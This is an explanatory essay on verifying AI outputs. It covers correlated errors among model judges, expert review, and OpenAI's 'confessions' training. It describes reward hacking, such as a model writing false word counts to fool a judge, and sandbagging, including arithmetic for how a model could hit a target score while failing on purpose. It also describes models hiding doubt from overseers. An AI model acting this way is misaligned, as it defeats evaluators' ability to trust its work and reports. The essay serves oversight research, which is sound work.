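In a test of 15 open models on fixed claims, such as which of two numbers is larger, up to 37% of the claims that a pair of models agreed were true were false, after adjustment for some models' tendency to say yes. In a related test that read the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The formula for joint errors shows why a more accurate checker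 usually helps more than one from a different family. If each model errs 20% of the time, lowering the correlation to 0.26 still leaves both wrong on 8.2% of claims, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that to 4.2%.

Unfortunately, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, although disagreement among the human markers may explain some of these errors.

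Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines the questions that every model fails, because no method of choosing among the models' answers can get those right. These made up 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems. On a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models solved each of the 130 questions, but this is weak evidence of collective knowledge because, with four options per question, 52 models guessing at random would almost always include a right answer.

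Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some errors that two models share, without an answer key. They give both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. Models trained to be consistent would mostly make this second kind of error.

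Software tests and machine-checked proofs are the strongest checks where they apply, because they don't depend on a model's judgment. But a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that passes without doing what the user wanted. The tests then measure the wrong thing in the cases where a proper solution is hardest to find.

Expert review covers the widest range of errors, but it becomes harder to interpret as models improve. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a model 30%, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the expert 95% of the time. If the model is also right 90% of the time, that figure falls to 50%. In the physics calculations of Chandra and colleagues, a reviewer who always overruled the model would have replaced several right answers with wrong ones.

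### When a model could misreport

All the uses of confidence so far assume that a model reports its uncertainty as well as it can. A model might instead have learned to hide doubt because confident answers earned more reward, or to understate its abilities to avoid the consequences of a high score. Its self-reports would be unreliable in either case. Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't rule this out, because a model could be accurate about trivia and still mislead about whether it had cheated on a test.

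Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, requires some self-knowledge. To hit an exact score, a model needs a good estimate of its own accuracy, and most models overestimate theirs. Suppose a model would get 80% of a test right but estimates that it would get 95%. To score exactly 50%, it tries properly on 53% of the questions (0.50/0.95) and fails the rest on purpose. Its score is then 42% (0.80 × 0.53).

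This offers less protection than it seems to. A model that only had to stay below 50% succeeded, and its overconfidence put it further below the limit. It could imitate a weaker model by failing the questions that look hard, which requires only the sense of difficulty that models largely share.

Barkan and colleagues argue that poor self-knowledge currently limits several risks from misaligned models, but warn that calibration could improve quickly. Self-knowledge also matters for misuse, since an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous in a cyberattack, where one failed action may get it detected. Better self-knowledge would make a model's reports more useful when they are honest, but it would also make it easier for a model to carry out dishonest plans.

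### Confessions

Developers can try to directly improve a model's willingness to report its uncertainty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task can keep that reward and earn another for admitting it.

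One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence although the real counts were different, which fooled a weak judge. In its confession, the model reported that it had missed the word counts. During training, its main answers got better at fooling the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model judged them. By the end, it confessed to nearly all of these failures.

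Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewards to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Tricking the judge has the higher expected reward. The confession is a separate choice, and even if a false one also has a 50% chance of success, an honest one has a higher expected reward if the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should be easy when the model can point to the trick it used.

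The argument is much weaker when the model reports no faults. A judge can check an admitted fault directly, but to check a report of no faults it has to search the answer for every possible one, which can be as hard as judging the original work. If the model and the judge share a false belief, the judge will reward the model for sincerely reporting that its answer is right.

OpenAI's results fit this limit. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. That would be about 9% of violations if half of the responses broke an instruction, and 44% if a tenth did. Almost all these failures to confess happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions therefore mainly reveal faults the model already has some information about, which don't include confident errors.

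In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues improved the training and compared confessions before and after it. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a clear failure instead of saying it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training changed little. The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which the model learned that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. It seemed to confess less often after training, but in most of the apparent misses, which were borderline, the model admitted giving wrong answers without admitting that it did so to stay under the limit.

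They also acknowledge that a fixed form may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. They suggest that a model may report better on its own work than on another model's because it still has access to the internal activations that produced the work, but they had not tested this. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept with small-scale training.

A model's persuasive admission of error isn't evidence of good judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's writing and later to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and words related to stereotyping appeared in 68 of its 114 sessions, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

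### Combining self-reports with other checks

Self-reports are useful because they take little effort to collect, are available for almost any kind of work, and sometimes contain information that outside checks lack. The model may have the only record of a shortcut it took or a step it was unsure about. But self-reports are least helpful for catching errors the model is confident about, and their reliability on familiar work doesn't carry over to the frontier. They add less to another check when both miss the same errors.

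Suppose an expert reviews the outputs from the same 1,000 frontier tasks and accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Without the confidence filter, the expert accepts 285 right outputs and 70 wrong ones, so 20% of the accepted work is wrong. If the expert sees only the 590 confident outputs and accepts right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, 228 right outputs and 35 wrong ones get through, so 13% of the accepted work is wrong. The filter saves 410 reviews and lowers the error rate, but it also removes 57 right outputs that the expert would have accepted.

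But the errors a model makes confidently may also be the ones that look most plausible to people. If all 70 errors that the expert would miss are among the confident outputs, filtering leaves 228 correct outputs and 70 wrong ones. The error rate rises to 23% because the filter has removed correct outputs but none of the errors the expert would miss.

To find out which case applies, a team can have experts check a random sample of confident outputs from the new work as thoroughly as possible. In the frontier example, a sample of 100 would contain about 59 errors, with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that the old threshold has failed. This check works only if the experts can recognise the errors given enough time, and on some research problems they may need weeks to be sure.
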